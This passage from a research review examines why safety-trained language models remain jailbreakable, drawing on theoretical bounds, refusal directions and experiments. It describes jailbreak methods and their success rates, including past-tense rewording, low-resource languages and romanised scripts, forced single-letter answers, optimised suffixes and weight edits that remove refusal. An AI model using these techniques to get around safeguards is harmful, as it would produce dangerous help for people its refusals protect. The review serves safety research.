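However, these results concern one token at a time, in old models, on text unrelated to refusal, whereas a useful harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens. Control over the first few tokens might be enough, because under the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described, a model that has started to comply often continues. Bhargava and colleagues did not test this.

Their theorem instead limits what a single self-attention head can output, based on the head's parameters and how much of the input the user controls. This is far from a similar limit for a whole model, which could prove that some outputs are unreachable. Barrier functions serve the same purpose in control engineering.

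### Behaviour that training makes rare

Bhargava and colleagues found by experiment that improbable outputs can be reachable. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a reason. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

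Safety training makes the weight $\alpha$ very small. But a prompt changes the weights, in the way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. After a prompt $s$, the log odds are

$$\log\frac{\text{weight of } P_-}{\text{weight of } P_+} = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The main assumption is that each sentence typical of $P_-$ adds at least $\beta$ to the log odds on average. After $n$ such sentences the log odds are at least roughly $\beta n - \log(1/\alpha)$, so the bad component takes over once $n$ passes $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$. The theorem makes this precise. Suppose that $P_-$ has an average behaviour score of $\gamma$ or worse, on a scale from −1 to 1. Then some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and it needs only this many sentences:

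$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

For traits such as agreeableness in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ is between 5 and 20. When $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 30, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in ten trillion. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula still gives only about seven sentences when $\beta$ is 5, and about two when it is 20. Making the behaviour a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences, even when $\beta$ is 5.

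Further theorems show that, if the assumptions hold, several common measures do not protect the model completely. A standing safety instruction increases the length of the prompt an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's refusals, because they are well-behaved text. Choosing the best of several answers helps very little, since choosing from 1,000 adds at most about one and a half sentences to the required prompt when $\beta$ is 5.

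Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable and used its text as the prompt. From their measurements, they predicted that the original model's behaviour would change after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. A standing instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. They also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger after safety training than before. From this, they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

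The most doubtful assumption is that $P_-$ behaves badly after every possible prompt. It requires the model to contain a component that misbehaves in every context and stays distinct from the rest. This is harder to accept than the claim that a model gives harmful text some probability, since language models give nearly any text some probability. Such a component might exist for a personality trait, but it might not for detailed technical help with something dangerous. The experiments covered only traits and opinions.

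The argument is close to a mathematical version of the semantic account of role-play, in which a prompt makes the model more likely to write as a different character. It also fits gradual conversations, in which each compliant reply adds evidence for that character. It explains nonsense suffixes less well, because the prompts in the proof are text that the bad component is likely to produce.

### Harmful answers that training leaves in place

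Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, divide each prompt into a concept, which is what the prompt is about, and a query, which is how it asks. An attacker keeps the harmful concept and changes the query. The argument rests on these assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query affects only how likely each one is.
- Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't remove them.
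- By changing the query, the attacker can move the model's distribution over answers a distance of up to $\varepsilon$ towards the harmful ones.

A jailbreak succeeds if harmful answers together reach a probability of at least $p$. This threshold can be small, because an attacker who can keep asking needs only about $1/p$ attempts. Su and colleagues then imagine drawing a model at random from those that training might produce. They prove that the attacker can jailbreak it with a probability of at least

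$$1 - \gamma_s\left(1 - \Phi\big(a + \varepsilon\sqrt{n-1}\big)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of possible answers, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ is larger when more of the possible answers are harmful. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly training has concentrated models in the safe region that the attacker can't reach, relative to an even spread.

Suppose that $n - 1$ is 10,000, $a$ is −2 and $\gamma_s$ is 1. An attacker who can't move the distribution has a guaranteed success probability of about 2%. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, the value inside $\Phi$ rises from −2 to 2, which raises the guarantee to about 98%. This small influence has a large effect because the formula multiplies it by the square root of the number of answers. But if $\gamma_s$ is 50, the formula gives −0.14 with the same $\varepsilon$, which guarantees nothing.

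The theorem is therefore weaker than the name Su and colleagues give it, "Jailbreak is unavoidable". It shows that a jailbreak is likely unless training concentrates the model in an extremely safe region, which is what developers want. Su and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, because a harmful subject allows a huge number of harmful answers and people can write only a limited number of safe ones. This argument isn't fully convincing, since a model doesn't need many different refusals and could put nearly all its probability on one. The theorem also depends heavily on its assumption about the attacker, because most of what we wanted to know is how large $\varepsilon$ is for a well-trained model.

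Prompts can also be hard to divide into concept and query. When a toxicology teacher asks about poisons, the mention of teaching could belong to either part. Su and colleagues reply that if a query changes which answers are possible, part of it belongs to the concept. They accept that harm depends on context and that their framework may not fully cover conversations.

Their analysis led to a practical change in training. Like Wei and colleagues, they blame the penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, since that behaviour includes harmful answers to harmful prompts. For those prompts only, they changed the penalty to keep the model close to how the earlier model behaves when a safety instruction precedes the request. Compared with ordinary preference training, this lowered the average success rate across plain requests and ten kinds of attack from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set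 of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. A helpfulness score fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6.

This supports their diagnosis of the penalty, but not the claim that jailbreaks are unavoidable. With ordinary preference training, their model answered 27.5% of the plain harmful requests in the first set, so it was far from well aligned.

### Directions that lead from refusal to an answer

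Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, try to describe what happens inside a model when a prompt gets past refusal, which none of the previous arguments does. They use the term "refusal-escape directions" for small changes to the input that push the model from refusing towards answering without changing how it interprets the harm in the request.

Each token enters a model as a list of numbers, its embedding. Chen and colleagues arrange the embeddings of a harmful prompt and of its jailbreak version in two tables of the same size, $X(\eta_0)$ and $X(\eta_\star)$, and connect them with a curve $X(\eta)$. Most points on the curve don't correspond to any text, but the model can still process them. The definition has these parts:

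- $U(X)$ is the set of directions in which a small change to the input affects the model's interpretation of the harm.
- $Y$ is a direction among the final hidden states along which answering and refusing differ, much like the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. The state's position along $Y$ is the behaviour signal.
- $J$ is the matrix of derivatives that shows how small changes to the input affect the final hidden states. Multiplying $Y$ by the transpose of this matrix gives $J^*Y$, the direction in which changing the input raises the signal fastest.
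- $P$ is a projection that removes whatever part of a direction lies in $U(X)$.

The refusal-escape direction is what remains of $J^*Y$ after the projection:

$$R_Y(X) = P(J^*Y)$$

If $R_Y$ is zero, any very small change that shifts the behaviour signal also affects how the model interprets the harm. If it isn't zero, some very small changes shift the signal without affecting that interpretation, and a jailbreak can combine many of them along the curve until the model answers.

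Suppose an input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Harm depends on $x_1$ alone, but the model refuses when the score $x_1 - 0.5x_2$ exceeds 1. At (3, 0) the score is 3, so the model refuses. Raising $x_2$ to 5 lowers the score to 0.5, so the model answers even though the harm is unchanged.

In this case $U$ is the direction (1, 0), since only $x_1$ affects harm. The direction (−1, 0.5) moves the input towards an answer fastest. Removing the part in $U$ leaves a refusal-escape direction of (0, 0.5), which raises $x_2$ without changing $x_1$. If the input starts at (3, 0), the model begins to answer when $x_2$ reaches 4. If the model instead refused whenever $x_1$ exceeded 1, the refusal-escape direction would be zero.

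### Where the directions come from

Chen and colleagues prove that a refusal-escape direction is exactly the sum of contributions from different parts of the network:

$$R_Y(X) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} S_t + S_T$$

The last term, $S_T$, comes from the "terminal source." By the final layer, information about harm occupies certain directions. If the decision to answer also depends on other directions, an attacker can use those. This happens in the example above, where the model has the correct value of $x_1$ at the end but its decision also uses $x_2$.

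The other terms come from leakage within the network. Suppose an early layer computes $h = x_1 - 0.5x_2$ and the model refuses when $h$ exceeds 1. The refusal-escape direction is still (0, 0.5), but it now comes from the early layer. The decision depends only on $h$, the model's internal measure of harm, which $x_2$ has already distorted. In a transformer, leakage can come from attention, multi-layer perceptrons, normalisation (which rescales the states) and residual connections (which add each layer's output to the earlier state).

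An attacker would use the same change of input against both versions of the example, but a developer would need to change the final decision in one and the early layer in the other.

### The trade-off between safety and usefulness

Training can't directly remove the contributions from normalisation, the connections between layers or the terminal source. Each disappears only if the surrounding parts of the network line up in a particular way. The proof assumes that the functions involved are real-analytic, which means that their values on any small patch determine their values throughout a connected region. Each contribution is therefore either zero everywhere in the region or nonzero at points arbitrarily close to any given point.

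To make refusal-escape directions zero for harmful inputs, the attention layers and perceptrons therefore have to compensate, but the same layers also produce useful answers to harmless requests. Chen and colleagues prove that if full compensation and useful answers require different functions, no setting of the model's parameters can provide both exactly.

Chen and colleagues call the trade-off conditional because they don't prove that the two functions differ in every real model, though they think it likely. A bigger limitation is that the result covers only exact compensation. The real-analytic function $1/(1+e^{-100x})$ is never exactly 0 or 1, but it is smaller than $10^{-21}$ at $x = -0.5$ and almost exactly 1 at $x = 0.5$. In the same way, a model could come extremely close to full compensation on harmful inputs and still answer harmless ones well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that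 a practical defence may only need to make these directions small.

### What the experiments measured

Chen and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, two Gemma 3 models and Llama-3.1-8B against five kinds of attack, including nonsense suffixes and rewriting by another model. For each combination of model and attack, they collected 100 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained a plain harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it didn't refuse. They lined up the words the two prompts shared, filled the gaps with placeholders whose embeddings were all zeros, and moved in a straight line from one prompt's embeddings to the other's.

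They assumed that harm fully explains the refusal of the plain request, because they had no independent measure of how the model interprets harm. They therefore set $U$ equal to $J^*Y$ at that prompt, which makes the refusal-escape direction zero there by construction. When they added the placeholders, a large refusal-escape direction appeared, and the terminal source contributed to it most consistently.

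This is weaker evidence than it seems. $U$ has no component at the new token positions, so any effect of those positions on the behaviour signal counts as an escape from refusal. But extra tokens can affect a language model's output on any prompt, including a harmless one. Testing whether the result is specific to safety would require the same measurement on harmless prompts.

A second finding has a similar problem. At the several points measured along each path, the refusal-escape direction consistently accounted for close to 100% of the change in the behaviour signal. Three of the five attacks keep the original request and add text around it, so the embeddings of the original words don't change along the path. Because $U$ involves only those words, the share should be almost exactly 100% whatever the model does. The other two attacks are a better test because they reword the request, but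 even there $U$ is only one direction among many thousands.

The timing results don't depend on the choice of $U$. Many jailbreaks succeeded in the first half of the path. For the Qwen3 models, many succeeded within the first 5%, while for Llama and Gemma success typically came between 20% and 60% of the way along. Refusal may therefore be easier to disturb in the Qwen3 models. However, Chen and colleagues counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, which is a looser definition than Xu and colleagues use. An input of faint, partly formed tokens might produce a confused reply, which would count as a success.

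The experiments included no failed attacks or harmless rewordings, and they didn't test whether shrinking the refusal-escape directions makes jailbreaks less likely. Chen and colleagues list all three as future work.

### Whether different texts can share an internal state

If a jailbreak and a harmless prompt produced the same hidden state, a monitor that reads only that state could not distinguish them. Many people would expect this to happen, since neural networks seem to discard information at every step. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) confirms that the main components of a transformer can turn different inputs into the same output. For example, a layer that rescales every list of numbers to length one turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8).

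Yet *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that the map from prompts to hidden states is almost always injective, so different prompts give different states. The two claims are compatible because they concern different sets of inputs. The collision between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is possible because we could choose any numbers, whereas a prompt has to use tokens from a fixed vocabulary. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length but a continuous range of possible states, so an exact match would be a remarkable coincidence. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* similarly treats models as invertible for restricted inputs but not for arbitrary ones.

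Injectivity doesn't protect a model from jailbreaks. Two different states can be so close that later layers treat them almost identically. They can also be far apart and still agree along the few directions that affect refusal. In the earlier example, the inputs (3, 5) and (0.5, 0) both have a score of 0.5, so the model answers both, even though the first is six times as harmful and the information about harm is still there.

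If the state identifies the prompt, a monitor could in principle recover from the state any harm a reader could find in the prompt, which is mildly encouraging. But a simple probe may not be able to do this, and numerical rounding could erase a very small difference between two states.

Injectivity also makes it harder to test the trajectory account by comparing prompts with nearly matching final states. Exact matches should almost never occur, so researchers would need to show that the small remaining difference doesn't explain the outcome.

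### From directions to real prompts

A refusal-escape direction can be nonzero and still be harmless in practice. Suppose the model in the example refused when $x_1 - 0.0001x_2$ exceeded 1. The direction, (0, 0.0001), would be nonzero, but an attacker starting from (3, 0) would have to raise $x_2$ to 20,000. If no prompt could raise it above 10, the model would always refuse the attacker's request.

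A large direction doesn't guarantee a jailbreak either, because attackers have to write text. If the available wordings allow $x_2$ to be only 0, 1, 2 or 3, the lowest score an attacker can reach from (3, 0) under the original rule, with its weight of 0.5, is 1.5, so the model still refuses. Real wordings are even more restrictive in one respect, because replacing a word changes many numbers at once and may also change the harm.

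A refusal-escape direction of zero at one prompt wouldn't make that prompt safe from attack, because derivatives describe only very small changes. Replacing a word is a larger change, and the model may respond quite differently to the new prompt.

Wolf and colleagues avoid the problem of reaching real text because their proof constructs an actual prompt and limits its length, and Bhargava and colleagues avoid it because they found real tokens by searching. But neither group shows which internal states make the attack possible, so their results are compatible with any of the accounts of jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues describe internal states, but they assume that a model's interpretation of harm depends only on certain directions. Their framework allows refusal to depend on those same directions alone, in which case the refusal-escape directions would be zero, and they don't prove that any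 real model is different.

An experiment could test whether real models are different. Researchers would first measure harmfulness separately, for example along a harmfulness direction. For each harmful request that a model refuses, they would then measure how far actual rewordings can move the behaviour signal while leaving harmfulness about the same. If this distance were better than a text-only classifier at predicting which requests attackers later managed to jailbreak, that would support the geometric account.

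## Whether success follows the meaning of a prompt or the model's internal state

Most jailbreaks change both the content of a request and the hidden states it produces, so we can't tell from their success alone which change mattered. To separate the two, some researchers ask for the same thing in another form, such as a different tense or language, and check whether the model still refuses. Others take jailbreaks that a reader would consider unrelated and check whether they work through the same internal change.

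On the semantic account, changing a prompt's form shouldn't affect a jailbreak's success much unless it also changes how the model understands the request. On the rule-based account, form can affect success by itself. On the geometric account, the refusal signal (the internal state's position along the refusal direction) should fall whenever the model stops refusing, whatever the prompt's form.

### Past and future tense

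In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They tried up to 20 rewrites of each request and counted a success if any produced a harmful answer. They repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table shows success rates as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Plain request | Future tense | Past tense |
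|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 39% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 94% | 98% |

Allowing 20 attempts makes any attack look stronger, but a single past-tense rewrite worked on GPT-4o for 57% of the requests. Under a stricter judge, the 20-attempt success rate on GPT-4o was 65% instead of 88%. These models are all out of date, and the attack is easy to train against, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison between tenses is still useful because both tenses had the same number of attempts and the past tense did better on every model.

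Rewriting a request in the past tense slightly changes its meaning. A demand for a plan becomes a question about how other people carried one out, and a reader would notice the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest a semantic explanation, that models may treat questions about history as more benign. They also suggest a rule-based one, that harmful requests in the training data may more often be about future or hypothetical events.

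Some evidence for the semantic explanation comes from o1-mini and o1-preview, early OpenAI models that reason before they answer. Putting requests in the past tense worked on 84% of them with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview, though many of the answers were less useful to an attacker. In successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning typically described the request as potentially harmful and then treated it as a historical question. If those summaries reflect how the models reached their answers, the models detected the possible harm but treated the request as acceptable because of its historical framing.

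A training experiment gives the rule-based explanation more support. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, so the model had learned something about the past-tense form that carried over to new requests. But it also refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. When refusals made up 2% of the examples, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model becoming more likely to refuse anything that sounded dangerous.

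R2D2's developers had trained it against nonsense suffixes, but it had almost no resistance to a change of tense. GPT-4o showed a similar gap. Suffixes that an algorithm had optimised for another model worked on 1% of requests, while putting requests in the past tense worked on 65% under the same judge. This fits the prediction that training against one form of attack leaves a model open to others.

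Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied only what the models wrote, so we can't tell whether the refusal signal fell when the tense changed. Their results are compatible with the geometric account but don't support it.

### The same request in eighteen languages

Translation is a cleaner test because a bilingual reader would say that a good translation asks for the same thing. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests into 17 other languages and paired each request with a harmless one of the same structure and length. They grouped the languages into four tiers by the amount of available training text, from English and Chinese at the top to Yoruba and Guaraní at the bottom.

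Llama-3.1-8B answered about 8% of the harmful requests in the top tier, over 70% in the lower two tiers, and all of them in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for many languages, showed the same pattern with smaller differences between tiers. However, the researchers counted any reply that their classifier didn't label a refusal as a success, and their coherence check mostly tested whether the reply was long enough and in a plausible language. A confused reply in Yoruba could therefore count as a success, so these figures are a better measure of how often the models failed to refuse than of how often they gave harmful help.

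Changing the script had an even larger effect in some languages. Aya answered 14% of the Korean translations, but 98% when the researchers spelled out the same Korean in Latin letters. For Hindi, the same change raised the share Llama answered from 15% to 99%. The words stayed the same, so a purely semantic explanation works only if the models misread them. The rule-based explanation is simpler, because safety training probably contained very little Korean or Hindi in Latin letters.

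The researchers also trained a separate harmfulness probe for each language on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and measured how well it distinguished harmful from harmless translations. For languages in the top three tiers, the AUROC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. For Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to chance in the late layers.

They then measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along each model's main refusal direction, which they had found using English prompts. In English the gap was 9.7 in Qwen, 6.1 in Aya and 2.8 in Llama. In the other languages it averaged 5.3, 3.8 and 0.75, and in the lowest tier it was near zero. So the size of the gap broadly tracked the outcome.

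Swahili is in the third tier, but unlike the other languages in that tier, its gap was close to zero in all three models. Attacks in Swahili succeeded about 95% of the time on Aya and Qwen. This gives the geometric account some support, because the internal measurement revealed a weakness that the amount of training text did not. The result is also compatible with the semantic account, since the models may understand Swahili requests poorly, which would explain both the weak signal and the missing refusals.

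Ifebi and colleagues conclude that in most failures the model represents the harm, but the representation doesn't reach the refusal direction strongly enough to trigger a refusal. The evidence for this is mixed. When they classified the failures layer by layer, both the harm signal and the refusal signal had weakened in most cases, and the refusal signal had never failed on its own. Across 18 languages, the strengths of the two signals were negatively correlated in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68), so languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal, but the correlation was positive in Qwen (+0.53). It is hard to draw a general conclusion from so few languages and correlations with opposite signs.

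The harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic. The researchers made each harmless prompt by replacing the harmful phrase, for example turning a letter that incites violence into one that encourages peace. This keeps length and structure the same, but a probe could learn to recognise violent vocabulary without detecting whether the model judges the request harmful. The researchers also didn't add the refusal direction back to the states of low-resource prompts, which would have tested whether the weak signal was why the models answered.

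### Asking for a letter

A multiple-choice question can ask for the same dangerous knowledge as an open-ended question but require only a single letter in reply. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity from a standard test of hazardous knowledge. They gave each question to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in its original form, and again with the options removed so that the model had to answer in its own words.

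The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions that Llama usually refused in open form. They were also about as accurate on those questions as on the rest. But Llama refused only about 10% of the open-ended attempts and Qwen about 1%, so the useful comparisons involve a minority of the questions.

The researchers then separated the parts of the prompt, using questions that Llama had refused in most open-ended attempts but answered correctly as multiple choice. They measured how likely Llama was to begin its reply with "I", the first word of nearly all its refusals and very few of its other replies.

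The probability was about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and the options. Adding a sentence that described the task as multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52, but adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05. Three wordings of the instruction had the same effect, and so did placing it in the system prompt or the user's message.

This result supports the rule-based account. The topic and the options stayed the same, and the only new element was an instruction that the model couldn't obey while refusing. Competing objectives would predict almost exactly this result. The semantic account explains less of it, because an instruction about format doesn't make the question any less dangerous. The sentence that explicitly described the request as a multiple-choice question had little effect, which counts against the idea that the instruction works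 by turning the request into an exam.

The refusal signal was also weaker in the multiple-choice form, at least in Llama. For questions that Llama usually refused, the state's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open form and 0.035 to 0.038 in the multiple-choice form, compared with about 0.03 for harmless prompts. In Qwen the difference was in the same direction, but it was small, noisy and based on only 67 refused questions. Qwen's behaviour changed without a clear change in the signal, which is either a small problem for the geometric account or a sign that the measurement was too weak.

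Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this, they switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little.

This may not be the release of a suppressed refusal. The probabilities of all possible tokens add up to one, so making the letters less likely is enough to make the other tokens, including "I", more likely. The refusal signal was also already weak at layer 11, while these heads are in layers 24 to 31. Later layers can't affect earlier ones while the model reads the prompt, so something else must have weakened the signal. In Qwen, switching off the corresponding heads didn't bring refusals back.

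### Suffixes that nobody can read

The nonsense suffix is the best test of the claim that a jailbreak's success can track the model's internal state without a readable change in the prompt's meaning. In the one case Arditi and colleagues studied, a suffix that jailbroke the model also lowered its internal refusal signal, while a random string of the same length did neither.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* adds evidence from more suffixes. In its main version of this attack, an algorithm searched for a different suffix for each harmful request. The researchers subtracted the model's hidden state for each plain request from its hidden state for the same request with the suffix. These differences formed a cluster, separate from the differences that other kinds of jailbreak produced.

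So the suffixes have similar effects inside the model, despite having different text. The shared effect may not be what defeats refusal, since any string of odd tokens at the end of a prompt could make the states similar, whether or not the attack works. A comparison with random strings and failed suffixes would show how much of the cluster reflects success.

### Using one jailbreak to stop another

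The main experiment in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* tests whether jailbreaks with different meanings share an internal cause. The October 2024 version used 352 harmful requests and 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models that are now old: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

For each jailbreak type that worked well on a given model, the researchers computed a jailbreak vector, which is the model's mean activation on the jailbreak prompts minus its mean activation on the same requests without the jailbreak. They used activations from the middle layer of each model and scaled all the vectors to the same length.

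They then collected 20 successful jailbreaks of each type that they had not used to build that type's vector. While the model processed these prompts and wrote its answers, they subtracted one vector from the hidden state of every token. If the vector captures something specific to its own type of jailbreak, subtracting it should leave the other types working. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length.

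Every attack in the test had succeeded before steering, so the starting success rate was 100%. The table shows the average success rate after steering across all the attack types tested on that model, for a selection of the vectors.

| Source of the vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense suffix | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Restrictive style rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
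| Ban on the wording of refusals | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Amoral character | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Request among poems | 1% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Request among unrelated tasks | 2% | 14% | 0% | 2% |
| Encyclopaedia article | 13% | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Random vector | 66% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

On three models, a vector derived from meaningless suffixes stopped every jailbreak in the test, including those based on personas and fiction. Vectors from readable jailbreaks also stopped suffix attacks. *Jailbroken* divides attacks into those that use competing objectives and those that exploit mismatched generalisation, and vectors from each group worked against attacks in the other.

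Adding the vectors had the opposite effect. On plain harmful requests, the suffix vector produced harmful answers 79% of the time in Vicuna 13B, 89% in Vicuna 7B and 93% in Qwen. Across all the vectors and models, the rate ranged from 27% to 93%, compared with 0% to 19% for the random vector. The vectors therefore capture something that can cause a model to answer harmful requests.

A vector's success rate didn't track that of the attack it came from. On Vicuna 13B, the amoral-character prompt succeeded 97% of the time and its vector only 50%. On Qwen, hiding the request among poems worked 30% of the time, while the vector from those prompts worked 84%. Scaling the vectors to equal length may explain part of this, because it removes any difference in how far each attack moves the model's internal state.

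The March 2026 conference version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* kept the main conclusion that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism.

### What the transfer result leaves open

The vectors were only moderately similar, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The earlier two-number example shows how such vectors can still substitute for one another.

Request B started at (2, 8), with a score of 7.6 along the refusal direction. The story moved it by (1, −8), to (3, 0). Suppose a persona prompt instead moves it by (−5, −3), to (−3, 5), where the score is 2.2, and the model answers both the story and persona versions. The two movements have a cosine similarity of 0.40. Subtracting the story's movement from the persona version gives (−4, 13) and a score of 8.0, so we expect the model to refuse again. The transfer works because both movements lower the refusal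 score, although they differ in most other respects.

The same subtraction would move harmless request E to (−2, 9) and give it a score of 6.0, higher than that of harmful request A. The model might then refuse E too, in which case the vector may stop other jailbreaks only by making the model more likely to refuse any request.

The transfer experiment used only harmful requests, so it can't rule this out. The random vector can't either, because most random directions are unrelated to refusal and wouldn't cause general refusal. The random vector also lowered success partly by damaging the output. With the amoral-character prompt on Qwen, only 30% of attacks still succeeded under the random vector, because the model had begun to produce fragments of text.

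Length and style may also be confounds. Each vector compares two prompts with the same harmful request, so topic largely cancels out, but the jailbreak version is usually longer and surrounds the request with other instructions. The vectors might therefore share a feature that means roughly "this request is part of a larger prompt". Subtracting that feature would make the model's state more like its state for a plain harmful request, which it refuses.

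Testing the vectors on harmless requests inside the same stories and personas would help distinguish these two explanations. The model should refuse those requests if the vectors cause refusal in general, but not if they only remove the effect of the surrounding text.

The 25 types also include the two controls from *Jailbroken*, the plain greeting and the reversed rules about refusal wording. These prompts have almost the same length and style as real attacks but are much less effective. If vectors built from them stopped jailbreaks as well as vectors from effective attacks, the shared component would probably reflect length or style. The researchers did not test this, because they built vectors only from effective attacks.

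### Clusters that follow meaning

The same study also contains evidence for the semantic account. In plots of how each jailbreak changed the hidden state, jailbreaks of the same type formed clusters. In the Vicuna models, types with related meanings were also near one another. Attacks that impose rules about style formed one group, evil personas another, and prompts that hid the request among creative-writing tasks a third. This grouping was weaker in Qwen and MPT.

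We should expect some clustering by type whatever the cause of success, because most types use a fixed template and prompts of one type share most of their words. Shared wording is a weaker explanation for the closeness of different templates with related meanings. That closeness suggests that the model represents features of a prompt's meaning, such as the use of a persona or a story, which fits the semantic account.

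The clusters and the transfer are compatible because the plots show the directions along which the changes vary most, which may not be the directions that affect refusal. In the worked example, the story and the persona would be far apart on such a plot but still lower the refusal score by similar amounts. So a jailbreak's meaning could determine most of its effect on the hidden state, while a smaller part of that effect, shared across jailbreaks, determines whether the model answers.

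### Why probes transfer less well than vectors

Kirch and colleagues came close to the opposite conclusion, because their probes often failed on attack types that were not in the training data.

The two studies tested different things, though. A jailbreak vector captures the difference between a jailbreak and the plain request, whereas the probes had to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones. If nearly every attempt lowers the refusal signal, but success depends on further details that vary with the type of attack, the vectors would all capture the drop and transfer well, while the probes would have to rely on those details and transfer badly.

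The small number of successful attacks may also have limited the probes. On Llama-3.2-3B, the most effective of the 35 attacks worked on about 42 of 300 requests (14%), and the median attack worked on six (2%). So few successes provide little training data for a probe and make the result of a test on one left-out attack imprecise.

This might also explain why the probes transferred better on the Mistral model. That model was much easier to jailbreak, with a median success rate of 26%, compared with 2% to 10% for the other models, so its probes may have had more varied examples.

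Accuracy can also understate transfer because it depends on a cut-off. If a new type of attack shifts all its prompts towards the "success" side, a probe can rank them perfectly and still misclassify half of them. AUROC on each left-out attack would show whether the probes had lost the relevant information or only needed a new cut-off.

Kirch and colleagues define a universal feature as one simple enough for current probes to find, and they accept that more complex shared features may exist. Their steering results don't settle whether each kind of jailbreak has its own features. Steering with a non-linear probe nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers in one direction and reduced it in the other, with little effect on general knowledge. But they ran that test on 100 plain harmful requests, so it shows only that the features affect refusal.

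### The same harmful behaviour from different internal changes

Could models that behave in the same harmful way differ inside? Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, studied this by changing the models' weights, the numbers that training sets, instead of the prompts. They made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests by three methods:

- training them to imitate harmful answers;
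- reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers;
- editing the weights so that the model could no longer write along the refusal direction.

All the resulting models scored close to the maximum for harmfulness on plain requests, but their internals were quite different. Imitation training changed the internals most, and reinforcement learning changed them least. Reinforcement learning also left much of the refusal signal in place, while the direct edit nearly removed it.

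Putting the original refusal direction back restored much of the refusal behaviour in the edited models and some of it in those trained by reinforcement learning, but none in those trained by imitation. The effect of the repair therefore depended on how each model had changed internally, even though their harmful behaviour looked the same.

In another test, Kabir and Tiganj told the models to reflect on safety before answering. This lowered the harmfulness score (from 1 to 5) from 5.0 to 1.0 in the Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 in the one trained by imitation. They present this as a general difference between the two methods, but their Llama figures don't support that. Those scores fell by similar amounts, from 5.0 to 2.7 with reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 with imitation.

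A further experiment suggests that refusal isn't divided by type of harm. Reinforcement learning on just eight prompts from one category, such as deception, usually made models answer harmful requests across 16 categories, with an average score of about 4.6. Models trained on different categories also became more similar to one another than to the original model. If models had separate rules for each type of harm, we'd expect the loss of refusal to stay closer to the category in the training prompts.

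But the training may have taught the models to comply with any request. When asked about things that don't exist, Llama made up an answer 16% of the time before reinforcement learning and 97% of the time after it. This is the reverse of the problem with steering that causes general refusal, because a model pushed to comply in general also answers harmful requests, regardless of how it normally links harm to refusal.

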